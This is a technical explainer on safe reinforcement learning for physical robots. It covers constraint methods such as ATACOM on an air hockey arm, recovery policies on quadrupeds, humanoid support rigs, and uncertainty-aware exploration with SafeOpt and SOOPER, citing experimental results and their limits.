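The last term moves the robot along the surface, and B contains the free directions. J contains the coefficients of the equations in step 4, and its pseudoinverse, J⁺, gives the smallest command that produces a required effect. c measures how far the robot has left the surface, and the constant λ sets how strongly the command pulls it back. If the robot is 1 cm beyond the wall and λ is 10, the term with c moves it back at 0.1 m/s. The term with ψ compensates for changes in the constraint that the robot didn't cause. If the wall moves towards the robot at 0.2 m/s, a robot touching it retreats at 0.2 m/s.

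Liu and colleagues prove that bounded disturbances then cause bounded violations. Suppose errors in the model and outside forces change the robot's speed by less than ω. A robot that starts within its limits will exceed them by at most

J_max · ω / λ,

where J_max is the most that the constraint can change per unit of movement. For the wall, J_max is 1, so an error of 0.05 m/s with λ = 10 allows a violation of 5 mm. The bound has the same form as the speed overshoot δ/λ on the H1, and it is useful only if somebody knows ω.

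The proof also assumes that some permitted command always satisfies all the equations. With seven joints, that requires no more than seven limits to be active at once. The proof treats time as continuous, but the robot acts in discrete steps, so raising λ cannot make the bound arbitrarily small in practice. At 50 decisions a second, any λ above 50 pushes the robot back further than it overshot.

Liu and colleagues tested how errors in the robot model affect ATACOM in a simulated version of the hitting task. They gave it maximum joint speeds between 50% and 150% of the true ones and trained a policy for 3 million steps at each setting. With the correct speeds, the robot broke a constraint in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because the decision rate was low and the joints didn't follow their commands exactly.

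When the speeds were too low, the robot generally had fewer violations but hit the puck more slowly. Speeds that were too high led to more violations because the joints received commands they couldn't carry out. Suppose the shoulder has to turn at 1.6 rad/s, in coordination with the elbow, to keep the mallet level, but can reach only 1.48 rad/s. With a reach of 0.8 metres, the mallet drifts up or down at about 0.1 m/s and, without correction, leaves its height band in about 0.2 seconds.

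### A day of practice on the real arm

The policy that scored in 87% of episodes in simulation scored in only 12% on the real table. It still hit the puck hard, but a small error in the strike direction is enough to miss the goal. Uneven air flow on the real table also made the puck drift, especially on the right-hand side.

Learning the task from scratch on the arm would have taken more than 100 hours, so Liu and colleagues took the policy trained in simulation and continued training it on the real table. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience as well as new attempts. A second robot with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each attempt.

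SAC relies on a value function, a neural network that predicts how much reward will follow an action. After training in simulation, its predictions were badly wrong for the real table, and updating the policy with them would quickly have ruined the policy. So the researchers recorded 100 episodes with the old policy and retrained only the value function on those before letting both networks learn. They also updated the networks between episodes so that the calculations didn't delay the arm, and smoothed the policy's random outputs over time.

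The fine-tuning took 3,000 episodes of about 29 seconds each, including the reset. After every 500 episodes, the researchers ran 100 more to measure performance.

| Policy on the real table | Success rate | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in simulation only | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| After 3,000 real episodes | 71% | 0.97 m/s |
| Planning method without learning | 30% | 1.23 m/s |

After the first 500 episodes, the policy scored less often than at the start. Its final improvement is much too large to be chance, since the margin of error over 100 test episodes is about ±9 percentage points. However, the result comes from a single run on one arm.

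The safety result is harder to judge because Liu and colleagues give no count of violations for the 3,000 training episodes, the ones that matter for safe exploration. They report that the largest violation in the test episodes was close to zero, and they state that the robot was safe at every time step. At the simulated rate of 0.1%, about three training episodes would have contained a violation. The arm got through the whole day of practice, which suggests that any violations were small.

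The 21 constraints also omit actuator limits on torque, acceleration and jerk, so the arm's low-level controller and command smoothing had to control these. Even so, this is a much stronger test than running a finished policy on hardware.

### The 2023 Robot Air Hockey Challenge

Liu and his colleagues had already compared ATACOM with other approaches in the Robot Air Hockey Challenge at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference. Teams could train on an ideal simulator, but the organisers tested their entries on a modified one with sensor noise, disturbances to the puck and moments when the robot lost track of it. Each team could run one test a day on the modified simulator.

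In the first stage, every entry had to complete 1,000 episodes of each of three tasks: hitting the puck into a goal, defending against a shot, and moving the puck into a good position for a shot. The organisers gave each entry a *deployability score*, which was the total of its penalty points. An episode added 3 points if the mallet left its permitted area, 2 if a joint exceeded a position limit and 1 if it exceeded a speed limit. Slow computation added between half a point and 2 points. An entry with 500 points or fewer counted as deployable.

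This standard was lenient. A robot could drive its mallet out of bounds in 166 of 1,000 episodes and still qualify. An episode with one brief violation also received as many penalty points as an episode with violations almost throughout. The table shows the success rates and the penalty points from each entry's worst task.

| Entry | Main approach | Hit | Defend | Prepare | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
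| AiRLIHockey | Planning with a model, partly learned | 54.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | Reinforcement learning with detailed rewards | 52.2% | 79.0% | 68.6% | 341 |
| SpaceR | Reinforcement learning with a learned model; geometry keeps the mallet level | 14.4% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 221 |
| Organisers' ATACOM baseline | Reinforcement learning with ATACOM | 18.4% | 36.1% | 30.1% | 33 |
| RL3_polimi | ATACOM for defending, tuned rules for the rest | 22.7% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 920 |

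ATACOM was by far the safest of these but scored on fewer than one shot in five. One other entry had no penalty points and never scored on the hitting task.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the competition that penalties can keep a robot safe in situations like those in training but "may fail catastrophically" in unfamiliar ones. Entries with more engineered parts, such as explicit calculations of the joint angles needed to keep the mallet level, complied better with the limits. The clearest example is RL3_polimi, whose reward penalised broken constraints. Its defending policy, which also used ATACOM, collected 1.5 penalty points, while its tuned rules for hitting collected 920. Defending and hitting differ in difficulty, but the organisers' ATACOM baseline collected only 23.5 penalty points on hitting.

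Even with ATACOM, the RL3_polimi team's first version kept exceeding the joint speed limits, and the team had to restrict the joints to low accelerations.

The second stage, a tournament of 15-minute games, fits the organisers' conclusion less well. A game with more than 45 penalty points no longer counted as deployable, and one with more than 135 was in the worst category. In the first round, Air-HocKIT outscored another team by 57 to 2 but lost because it had 238.5 penalty points to its opponent's 40. The organisers traced the penalties to a faulty implementation. After the team fixed it, Air-HocKIT collected between 3 and 17 penalty points a game. AiRLIHockey, the engineered entry that won the tournament, collected between 54 and 78, so none of its games counted as deployable.

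Air-HocKIT's result doesn't contradict the organisers, because the team had trained its agent for conditions like those in the test. It estimated the sensor noise from recorded games and added both noise and tracking loss to training. It also adjusted the masses, friction and controller settings in its simulator until the simulated arm moved like the one in the tests. Before that, the two arms' movements had differed by up to 1 cm, half the margin on the mallet's height. We can't tell from the competition which part of an entry made it safe, because there were so few teams and each combined several methods.

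None of the entries ran on the real arms as submitted. Gathering the observations, computing the action and carrying it out took about 40 milliseconds, a delay the simulator didn't include. A mallet moving at 1 m/s travels 4 cm in that time. The organisers therefore added a safety layer that checked each command for collisions with the table and for speeds and accelerations the arm couldn't reach. It also corrected small errors in the mallet's height and lifted the mallet when it flipped over. A gas spring in the rod and a foam core in the mallet absorbed some of the remaining errors.

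The top three teams' entries also needed hand tuning, with a lot of help from the organisers, so this stage didn't count towards the result. The entries played two full games and performed considerably worse than in simulation. None of them learned on the hardware.

### Moving freely away from a limit

ATACOM slows the robot near a wall, whether it is moving toward the wall or away from it. In the example with β = 1, a robot 1 cm from the wall that is commanded to move away at 1 m/s starts at 0.01 m/s. It takes about 4 seconds to get half a metre away, while an unrestricted robot would take half a second. A robot that gets close to a limit early in training can therefore spend much of an episode there.

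*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* removes this restriction. At each decision, the program checks whether the policy's output would bring the robot closer to each limit and ignores the limits the robot is moving away from. In the example, the robot leaves the wall at the full 1 m/s but approaches it as slowly as before. With a perfect model, the original guarantee still holds, because the method changes only actions that were already safe.

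The researchers tested it with 15 training runs per method on the seven-joint hitting task, a simpler three-joint arm, and a small drone. The robots learned faster than with the original ATACOM and often performed better by the end of training. On the hitting task, they scored more often and hit the puck faster, but the faster motion could cause small constraint violations because the model leaves out the motors' torques and the low-level controller. Violations were otherwise similar or lower, except at the start of training, when the robots moved more freely.

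That exception matters on hardware because the start of training is the riskiest part. All of these tests ran in simulation, and the researchers name learning from scratch on a real air hockey table as a goal for future work.

In the same tests, SAC couldn't learn the seven-joint task at all without constraints. The constraints appear to have helped learning rather than slowed it, by confining the search to motions that keep the mallet on the table, which are the only ones that can hit the puck.

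### What the method has to know

ATACOM needs to know the constraints and the robot's dynamics in advance. Liu acknowledges this limitation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* and adds that someone has to check the constraints carefully for each new task. If the designer leaves out a lamp next to the table, the safety guarantee doesn't cover collisions with it.

The researchers reply in Robohub that this knowledge often exists. Manufacturers and engineers know how a robot's joints move its hand, and they can write joint limits and fixed obstacles as formulas. The air hockey experiment supports this. The policy had to learn how the real puck slides and bounces, but the constraints depended only on the arm and the table, which people can measure beforehand.

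ATACOM is less reliable when obstacles move, and it then needs to know the speed of each one, though not a full model of its behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional simulation with ten obstacles moving in circles. When the obstacles moved at half the robot's top speed, the robot always reached its target without a collision if it knew their exact speeds. It succeeded 93% of the time if it estimated the speeds from noisy positions, and 55% if it assumed the obstacles were standing still. With obstacles one and a half times as fast as the robot, these success rates fell to 87%, 58% and 24%. The robot sometimes failed even when it knew the exact speeds, because ATACOM doesn't plan ahead and several obstacles can close in on the robot at once.

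The researchers propose learning constraints that nobody can write down. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* for distances to people and furniture, before the robot started to explore. A later version, D-ATACOM, learns during training to predict how much the policy will violate the constraints in future, and adds a margin for uncertainty in that prediction. Until the predictions are accurate, the robot can still break the limits it is learning. According to *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, much of the danger comes from an initial phase without constraints. On one simulated task, the robot learned faster and was safer when the researchers dropped that phase and had it learn the immediate constraint instead of predicting future violations.

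## Quadrupeds that learn to walk on hardware: exploration without a safe way to stop

An industrial arm is usually safe once it stops, so Kiemel and Kröger could use braking as the backup for every motion. A walking robot can't stop safely in the middle of a step. A trotting quadruped has only two feet on the ground at a time, and if its joints lock then, it tips over the line between those feet. If its body is 0.3 metres above the ground, it tips like an upside-down pendulum, and its lean doubles about every 0.12 seconds.

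To stay upright, the robot has to put a foot at the *capture point*. In the pendulum model, this point lies v · √(h/g) from the spot below the body, in the direction of motion, where v is the body's speed, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the body is 0.3 metres high and drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, the robot has to put a foot about 9 cm to the side. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on where the legs can reach in time, as well as on joint limits.

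When the robot falls, the impact loads its joints from outside, so limiting the motors' torque doesn't prevent damage. A person or another controller then has to stand the robot up before it can continue learning.

### Learning with few human interventions

In an early experiment, Minitaur, a 7 kg quadruped with eight motors, learned to walk in two hours, but people had to reset it more than a hundred times. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) set out to remove most of that work in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*. People had to step in when the robot left the training area or fell.

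To keep the robot in the area, the researchers had it learn to walk forwards and backwards in the same session, with a separate policy for each. At the start of every episode, the program picked the policy that should take the robot towards the centre. It also ended an episode early if the robot was about to cross the boundary. In simulation, this reduced the number of times the robot left the area to 5–10% of the number when it learned only one direction.

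To reduce falls, they limited how far the body could tilt:

f = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|).

The expected value of f must not be negative, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces this, as in Safety Gym. Because the constraint applies to an average, it discourages tilting but can't rule out a fall. For example, a step with a pitch of 25° gives f = −10°, but two steps with a pitch of 10° make up for it.

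On flat ground, Minitaur learned to walk in both directions in about 1.5 hours. Two of the three runs needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets after the robot got stuck in a corner. Learning took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats with crevices. Training on these surfaces required 20 to 30 manual resets, largely because the training areas were smaller.

A run without manual resets can still include many falls. After a fall, Minitaur stood up by itself using a hand-designed controller, which took more than 12 seconds each time, longer than a whole episode. Ha and colleagues count falls only in simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times during training with the constraint and more than 100 times without it. A well-chosen fixed penalty led to even fewer falls, but finding it takes repeated training runs, each of which would add falls on hardware.

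*Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021) also accepted that the robot would fall. It combined automated resets and fall recovery with fine-tuning on the real robot.

### Switching to a recovery policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, tried to prevent the falls instead. They used a *recovery policy*, a backup policy that actively brings the robot back to a stable stance. A second policy, the learner, explores and improves. The program switches between them as follows:

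1. While the learner is in control, check the robot's current state at every step.
2. If the state is in the *trigger set*, where the robot is close to falling but should still be recoverable, give control to the recovery policy.
3. While the recovery policy is in control, forecast what would happen over the next w steps if the learner took over.
4. If none of the forecast states is in the trigger set, return control to the learner. Otherwise continue the recovery and check again at the next step.

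For the Unitree A1, a quadruped weighing 12.7 kg, the trigger set contains every state in which at least one of these conditions holds:

- The body is lower than 0.2 metres or higher than 0.3 metres.
- The roll or pitch is more than 0.26 rad, about 15°.
- The sideways speed is more than 0.5 m/s.
- The roll changes faster than 0.5 rad/s.

The researchers first set these limits to keep the A1's capture point within 10 cm. At the greatest permitted height and sideways speed, the pendulum formula gives a capture point of 8.7 cm. The researchers then ran a random policy on the real robot and adjusted the limits until the limits prevented falls.

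The forecast uses a simplified model that treats the robot as a single rigid body pushed by its feet. Suppose the recovery policy has reduced the roll to 0.15 rad, but the robot is still rolling outwards at 0.4 rad/s. If the model predicts that this rate would stay constant with the learner in control, the predicted roll after 10 steps of 0.016 seconds is about 0.21 rad, and the learner gets control back. With a 20-step forecast, the predicted roll would be about 0.28 rad, which is past the limit, so the recovery would continue.

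If the forecast is too optimistic, the learner takes over too early. In the example, the roll rate might rise to 0.6 rad/s instead of staying at 0.4, which would put the robot back in the trigger set and return control to the recovery policy at the next check. The mistake adds a switch between policies, but it causes a fall only if the recovery fails. If the forecast is too pessimistic, the recovery policy stays in control longer than necessary, and the learner gets less practice.

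The method doesn't prove that recovery works from every state in the trigger set. It also makes no forecast while the learner is in control, whereas Kiemel and Kröger's program tests a backup before the arm moves. Between checks, a sudden slip could put the robot in a state it can't recover from. Assuming linear dynamics, Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how much an inaccurate model can worsen task performance, but this bound doesn't limit the number of falls.

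The learner also loses 1 point of reward for each step on which the recovery policy acts. Without this penalty, it could learn to rely on the recovery policy, as the simulated disc relied on its filter when it trained without a penalty.

### Falls in simulation and on the real A1

The simulated robot was a Laikago, which is about twice as heavy as the A1. Averaged over four tasks, it fell 48.6% less often than with the methods Yang and colleagues used for comparison. The table shows how the length of the forecast affected one of these tasks, a "catwalk" in which the robot walks with its left and right feet close together.

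| Forecast | Falls in training | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.08 s | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 0.16 s | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.24 s | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 0.32 s | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Recovery RL, an earlier method in which a neural network predicts danger, intervened more than twice as often as the new method did with any of these forecasts, yet the robot fell more. With the new method, longer forecasts prevented falls and reduced the reward only slightly. Halving the limits on sideways speed and roll rate worked less well. The reward dropped by more than half, and falls decreased only from 335 to 275. That decrease could be chance, because the second figure varied by ±137 between runs.

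Even with the standard forecast of 0.16 seconds, the robot fell in 2.5% of the catwalk episodes. It fell in 7.2% of episodes when balancing on two legs and 9.5% when learning to pace, which means moving both legs on the same side together.

The real A1 fell far less often.

| Task on the real A1 | Training time | Falls | Manual resets | Steps under recovery, at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 min | 0 | 0 | 20% |
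| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | 0 | 6.8% |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 min | 4 | not reported | 82.5% |

The paper reports fewer than five falls for the balancing task, and Yang (2022) gives the exact number in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*. The training times exclude automatic repositioning and battery changes, which may be why they total 102 minutes rather than the 115 minutes in the paper's abstract.

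These results don't test the forecast, because the researchers lacked the computing power to run it on the real robot. Each recovery lasted one second instead. They also replaced the learned recovery network with a conventional controller tuned in simulation, which worked better on the hardware.

The A1 could also walk before it started learning. The learner chose quantities such as stepping frequency and foot positions, and a conventional controller turned these into torques. This made exploration much safer than it would have been with random joint commands. For the balancing task, the learner had trained in simulation first, and the recovery policy was still in control for 67.5% of steps at the end.

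The walking and catwalk tasks together ran for 74 minutes without a fall, which shows with 95% confidence that the average rate was below about one fall every 25 minutes. This is still a good result for hardware, since the methods without a recovery policy couldn't collect the 10 episodes needed for a single update without falling.

### Learning outdoors in 20 minutes

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, let the A1 fall and focused on making it learn quickly. The robot learned to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces, including a lawn, a layer of bark and a hiking trail. Its policy set target angles for all 12 joints 20 times a second, with no lower-level walking controller. For the first minute, the robot's actions were random.

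An episode ended when the robot's roll or pitch exceeded 30°, twice the angle that triggered recovery in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The reset policy from *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* then stood the robot up. When the robot reached the edge of the training area, a person picked it up and moved it. Smith and colleagues don't say how often the robot fell or had to be reset by hand. They report that on flat ground the robot was unstable after 5 minutes, and after 10 minutes it still hadn't learned to keep its balance while taking larger steps.

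They reduced the risk by restricting the actions. Each joint could move only 0.2 or 0.4 rad from its default angle, and the simulated robot made no progress without this restriction. The real robot failed less often when its default pose had more bent legs. Foam tiles on the indoor floor and a protective shell on the robot limited the damage from the remaining failures.

Early on, the researchers rewarded speed in the direction the robot's body was facing, and the robot learned to dive onto its head, because a body that pitches downwards moves quickly in that direction. They fixed this by measuring speed along the ground instead.

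### Why most researchers train legged robots in simulation

In its 20 minutes, the A1 collected about 20,000 samples. According to Smith and colleagues, an earlier project collected 14.7 million samples, or about 80 hours of walking, in the same time by running simulated ANYmal robots in parallel. A real robot that fell every 30 seconds would fall 9,600 times in 80 hours. Another project trained a policy for the A1 in one day on 1.2 billion samples, equivalent to about 4.5 months of experience.

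Most researchers therefore train legged robots in simulation and rely on zero-shot transfer. To prepare the policy for differences between the simulator and the real robot, they vary properties such as friction and mass during training. Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gait in Eight* that the policy learns to control a wide range of approximate robots rather than the particular one it will run on. It also doesn't keep learning as the joints wear, the battery runs down or someone changes the hardware.

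Some surfaces are also hard to simulate. The foam mattress and the doormats in Ha and colleagues' experiments had complex material properties and fine details, and a policy trained on flat ground couldn't walk on either.

A robot that keeps learning can adjust to such changes. In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) trained a quadruped entirely in the real world and varied how freely it explored as training went on. It learned to walk within minutes, kept improving where earlier methods had levelled off, and adapted to changes in its dynamics.

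### How often robots still fall

Bohlinger and colleagues trained HoneyBadger, a 12 kg quadruped, with an algorithm that runs on an ordinary laptop. They compared a policy that sets the joint targets directly with one that adjusts a built-in pattern for stepping in place. The robot learned to walk forwards in 500 seconds of motion, and a person had to intervene after every fall. The table includes the time spent on resets and evaluation.

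| Task | Controller | Falls | Total time | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, office | Joint targets | 15 | 25 min | 0.85 m/s |
| Forwards, office | Stepping pattern | 38 | 30 min | 0.30 m/s |
| Forwards, outdoors | Joint targets | 19 | 19 min | 0.25 m/s |
| Forwards, outdoors | Stepping pattern | 39 | 17 min | 0.33 m/s |
| All directions, outdoors | Joint targets | 6 | 25 min | Only stood |
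| All directions, outdoors | Stepping pattern | 43 | 33 min | 0.25 m/s |

The stepping pattern had never caused a fall during training in simulation, but the robot fell 38 times with it in the office, about once every 13 seconds of motion. Bohlinger and colleagues explain that the real robot kept triggering the protection that stops it when a joint nears its position limit, which caused many unnecessary falls. The same protection would usually have been harmless on an arm.

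The robot with the fewest falls in the table learned to stand still. Fall counts, like the costs in Safety Gym, mean little without a measure of how well the robot did its task.

A 60 kg robot can't afford to fall this often. If it falls from the same height as Minitaur, it hits the ground with almost nine times the energy. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a Unitree B1 of this weight from scratch with a reward that shifts from speed to balance as the robot tilts. The weight on forward speed is

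1 − (roll / 0.2)² − (pitch / 0.2)²,

or 0 if that is negative, with angles in radians. The remaining weight goes to penalties for tilting. With a roll of 0.1 rad and a pitch of 0.06 rad, speed has a weight of 0.66. At a roll of 0.2 rad it has none, and the robot learns only to tilt less. The method uses estimates from recent episodes and allows for three standard deviations of variation, so the penalty, unlike a Lagrangian multiplier, grows before the robot reaches the limit.

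The robot also explored gently, starting from a standing position with every weight in its gait controller at zero. The program randomly changed these weights once per episode instead of adding noise to every command, so each trial was a smooth, repeating motion. This wasn't enough by itself. A simulated B1 with the same controller and no penalty tilted by more than 30°. In simulation, a carefully tuned fixed penalty was nearly as safe as the new method, but the robot ended up slower.

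On hardware, the B1 completed five trials of almost an hour each without a fall. Its roll and pitch stayed below 10°, and it was walking at 0.3 m/s after about 40 minutes. A person turned it around near the boundaries. The researchers used a wheeled frame with slack ropes to catch the robot if it fell, but set up the frame so that it wouldn't help the robot balance.

Five trials are too few to establish that falls are rare. Even if the chance of a fall were 40% per trial, the robot would get through five trials without falling about 8% of the time. The method also limits only the expected tilt, and it relies on small changes in gait having only small effects on the robot's motion. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong found that the method couldn't guarantee that a simulated one-legged hopper, which is much less stable, wouldn't fall.

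### Limiting what changes after simulation

A robot can also learn to walk in simulation and do only the last part of its training on hardware. *SLowRL* (2026) fine-tunes jumping and trotting on a Unitree Go2 this way, using a recovery policy to prevent unsafe states. It allows only changes to the network's weights that follow a simple pattern. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the simplest version learns 512 numbers instead of 65,536. That version was enough to restore the performance the policy had lost on the real robot. Fine-tuning took 46.5% less time than with ordinary PPO, with almost no safety violations. The recovery policy is still necessary because the restriction limits the kinds of change the robot can learn, but not their size.

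*Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) limits random exploration to a learned model of the robot. In the new environment, the humanoid executes the policy's output without added noise. This prevents falls caused by noise, but the policy can still be wrong, especially just after an update based on an inaccurate model.

### Holding up a humanoid

Humanoids are less stable than quadrupeds, so researchers usually hang them from a fixed frame, or gantry, while the robots learn. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, note that a gantry limits where the robot can go and often drags it off balance. They used a robot arm instead, connected by four elastic ropes to the shoulders of ToddlerBot, a 3.4 kg humanoid 0.56 metres tall. The arm measures the force in the ropes and follows the robot's horizontal movements. If the robot leans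 too far or pulls too hard, the arm lifts it and starts a new attempt.

After learning to walk in simulation, ToddlerBot practised on a treadmill for 20 minutes, which doubled its walking speed. The researchers kept the policy network fixed and adjusted only a short list of numbers that describes the robot's dynamics. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, performance improved at first and then collapsed.

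The support also affected what the robot learned. When the arm was held high throughout training, the robot's reward rose quickly, but it learned to rely on the ropes and did badly once the arm was lower. When the arm was low from the start, the robot fell often early in training. Hu and colleagues got the best results by gradually lowering the arm 2 cm over 50,000 steps. They measured success by speed, body tilt and the force on the ropes rather than by the number of falls.

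Their arm can lift only 5 kg. For a full-size humanoid they suggest an industrial arm or an overhead crane.

Without ropes, a humanoid can reduce the damage by controlling how it falls. *SafeFall* (2025) uses one network to predict when a Unitree G1 is about to fall and another to control the landing. In a sideways fall, the robot turns to land on its rigid torso and keeps its head camera facing up. In a forward fall, it stretches out its arms to absorb the impact. A controlled fall is the closest equivalent to an arm's braking motion, since it brings the robot to rest, but only after an impact.

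## A race car with uncertain dynamics: exploring outward from a policy known to be safe

Yang and colleagues set by hand the limits that triggered the A1's recovery policy, using a simple formula for when the robot would tip over. A race car that slides through corners is harder to predict because its path depends on tyre grip, which changes with speed, steering and the floor. Nobody knows exactly how the car will take a corner at 4 m/s until it has tried. The car therefore has to act before the program has the data it needs to know which actions are safe.

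One approach is to start with a behaviour already known to be safe. The program tries something slightly different and uses the result to judge how much further it can go. The program needs a model that gives an error bar with every prediction, so that it can distinguish well-supported predictions from guesses. Researchers first used this approach on a drone with two adjustable settings, and later on a remote-controlled car driven by a neural network.

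### Tuning a drone without crashing it

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) had a program tune the controller of a Parrot AR.Drone while it flew. The controller had two settings, or gains, which determined how strongly the drone corrected position errors and how strongly it damped its speed. The researchers started with gains that kept the drone stable but made it fly badly. The program could choose from 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to crash the drone.

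In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways, and the program scored the flight. It then used a *Gaussian process* to predict the score of every other combination. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose error bars are narrow near settings it has data on and widen with distance. The algorithm, a version of SafeOpt, repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the predicted score and its standard deviation for every combination of gains.
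2. Mark a combination as safe if its predicted score minus two standard deviations is above a threshold.
3. Among the safe combinations, keep those that could be the best, and those near the edge that could show further combinations to be safe.
4. Fly with the one whose score is most uncertain, and add the result to the data.

After 30 flights, the program had found gains that made the drone respond quickly and smoothly, without trying any that scored below the threshold. The researchers note that ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which searches similarly but without the safety test, would have started with gains that make the drone unstable.

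The margin of two standard deviations limits the risk of each flight rather than of the whole session. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, a combination at the edge has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent flights at the edge would have about a 50% chance of including at least one unsafe flight. The actual risk was lower because many flights were well inside the edge. The theory behind SafeOpt uses a wider margin that covers all flights together, but Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) say in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that it may be too cautious for experiments.

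The error bars also depend on how quickly the researchers assumed the score changes with the gains. They expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain to make a big difference. Suppose a flight scores two standard deviations above the threshold, using the standard deviation the model assigns to scores before any data are collected. Without measurement noise, the program is then allowed to change one gain by about 0.03. If the researchers had assumed that scores change half as quickly, the program could have changed the gain by 0.06, perhaps into the unstable region.

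Berkenkamp and colleagues fix their assumptions about this rate of change before the first flight, rather than estimating it from the flights. If the first few flights all scored about the same, the estimate would imply that the gains hardly matter, and the program's error bars would shrink just before it tried new gains.

In the first experiment, a flight counted as safe if its score was good enough. That works for instability, because an unstable drone scores badly, but a drone with aggressive gains can score well and still exceed its limits. The 2016 version lets engineers add separate constraints, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight, and predicts each one with its own error bars.

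SafeOpt's main limitation is the number of settings it can handle. The number of combinations multiplies with each added gain, as it does with each added joint in an arm's safe set, and the networks that control robots often have thousands of weights. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) extended the approach to drones whose behaviour changes during use, but still tuned only a few gains. SafeOpt also treats each flight as a single experiment, so it can't switch to different settings partway through.

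### From whole trials to single actions

The same two-deviation rule can decide whether a car should take a particular action. Suppose five neural networks, trained on the same driving data, predict that the car will pass a tyre with 0.13, 0.21, 0.30, 0.39 and 0.47 metres to spare. The average is 0.30 metres and the standard deviation is about 0.12. Two standard deviations below the average is 0.06 metres, which is just enough if the required margin is 0.05. If the average were the same but the standard deviation were 0.16 metres, the lower bound would be −0.02 metres, and a cautious policy would have to take over.

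*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the total cost of an episode instead of a single distance. Its algorithm, SOOPER, needs a *prior policy*, a cautious policy trained beforehand in a simulator or from recorded data. SOOPER also trains an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that each learn to predict the car's next state. The spread of their predictions serves as the error bar.

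Before each action, the program checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d,

where d and γ are the budget and discount factor, as before, and t is the number of steps so far. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the car takes the proposed action a now and follows the prior policy from then on. It adds up the predicted costs and, at every step, a penalty of λ times the model's uncertainty.

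For example, suppose the budget is 15, the car has already incurred a cost of 4, and the model predicts a further cost of 5. The uncertainties along the predicted path add up to 0.5, and λ is 10. Without discounting, the total is 4 + 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 14, so the car takes the action. If the uncertainties added up to 0.8, the total would be 17, and the prior policy would take over.

Every accepted action leaves the car with a known way to finish the episode within its budget, much like the verified braking motion in Kiemel and Kröger's experiments. In the version Wendl and colleagues analyse, the prior policy stays in control until the episode ends, whereas the A1's recovery policy handed control back as soon as the forecast looked safe.

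### Learning in imagined episodes

The new policy learns mostly from episodes simulated with the ensemble, where a crash does no damage. If an action in one of these episodes would trigger the switch on the real car, the episode ends and the policy receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point.

Suppose the prior policy takes a long detour around the tyres and would earn a reward of 4 from the current position. A tighter line that never triggers the switch would earn 9, so the new policy learns to take it. If the tighter line triggers the switch immediately, it earns no more than the detour. The learning algorithm doesn't need a separate constraint or a Lagrange multiplier, because the early ending already makes unsafe actions less attractive.

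Wendl and colleagues tested letting imagined episodes continue past the switch. On a simulated race car and a cart that has to swing up a pole, the policy kept incurring high costs because nothing in its training showed that the prior policy would intervene.

SOOPER also rewards the policy for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The same uncertainty adds to the predicted cost, so the car collects data in uncertain states where this pessimistic cost still fits the budget. The new data reduce the uncertainty, which lowers the predicted cost and lets the car go a little further in the next episode. In the pole task, an exploration reward that was too small kept the safe region from growing, and one that was too large wasted episodes.

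The prior policy also makes learning faster. In a simulated navigation task from Safety Gym, the researchers halved the goal's size and compared two backups, the prior policy and a hand-written rule that brakes the robot. Braking kept the robot within its budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with the prior policy. With either backup, a new policy started from scratch did not succeed within the 200 available episodes.

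### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. This is stronger than the usual CMDP guarantee, which applies only to the final policy. They also prove that the average gap in reward between the learning policy and the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as training continues.

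The safety result depends on five assumptions:

- The true motion of the car always lies within the model's error bars, including in places the car has never visited.
- Random disturbances are independent of one another and follow a bell curve with a fixed spread.
- A small change in the state or action can change the motion, the reward and the cost only by a limited amount, and the researchers know that limit.
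- The car's dynamics are no more complicated than a chosen statistical model allows, again with a known bound.
- The prior policy stays within the budget under every model of the car that is plausible at the start.

The real car doesn't meet all of these assumptions. Its cost jumps from zero to the car's full kinetic energy at the edge of an obstacle, which breaks the third assumption. Delays in motors and cameras can make the disturbances depend on one another. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that range from −1 to 1. This violates the second assumption, but SOOPER still kept the cost within its budget.

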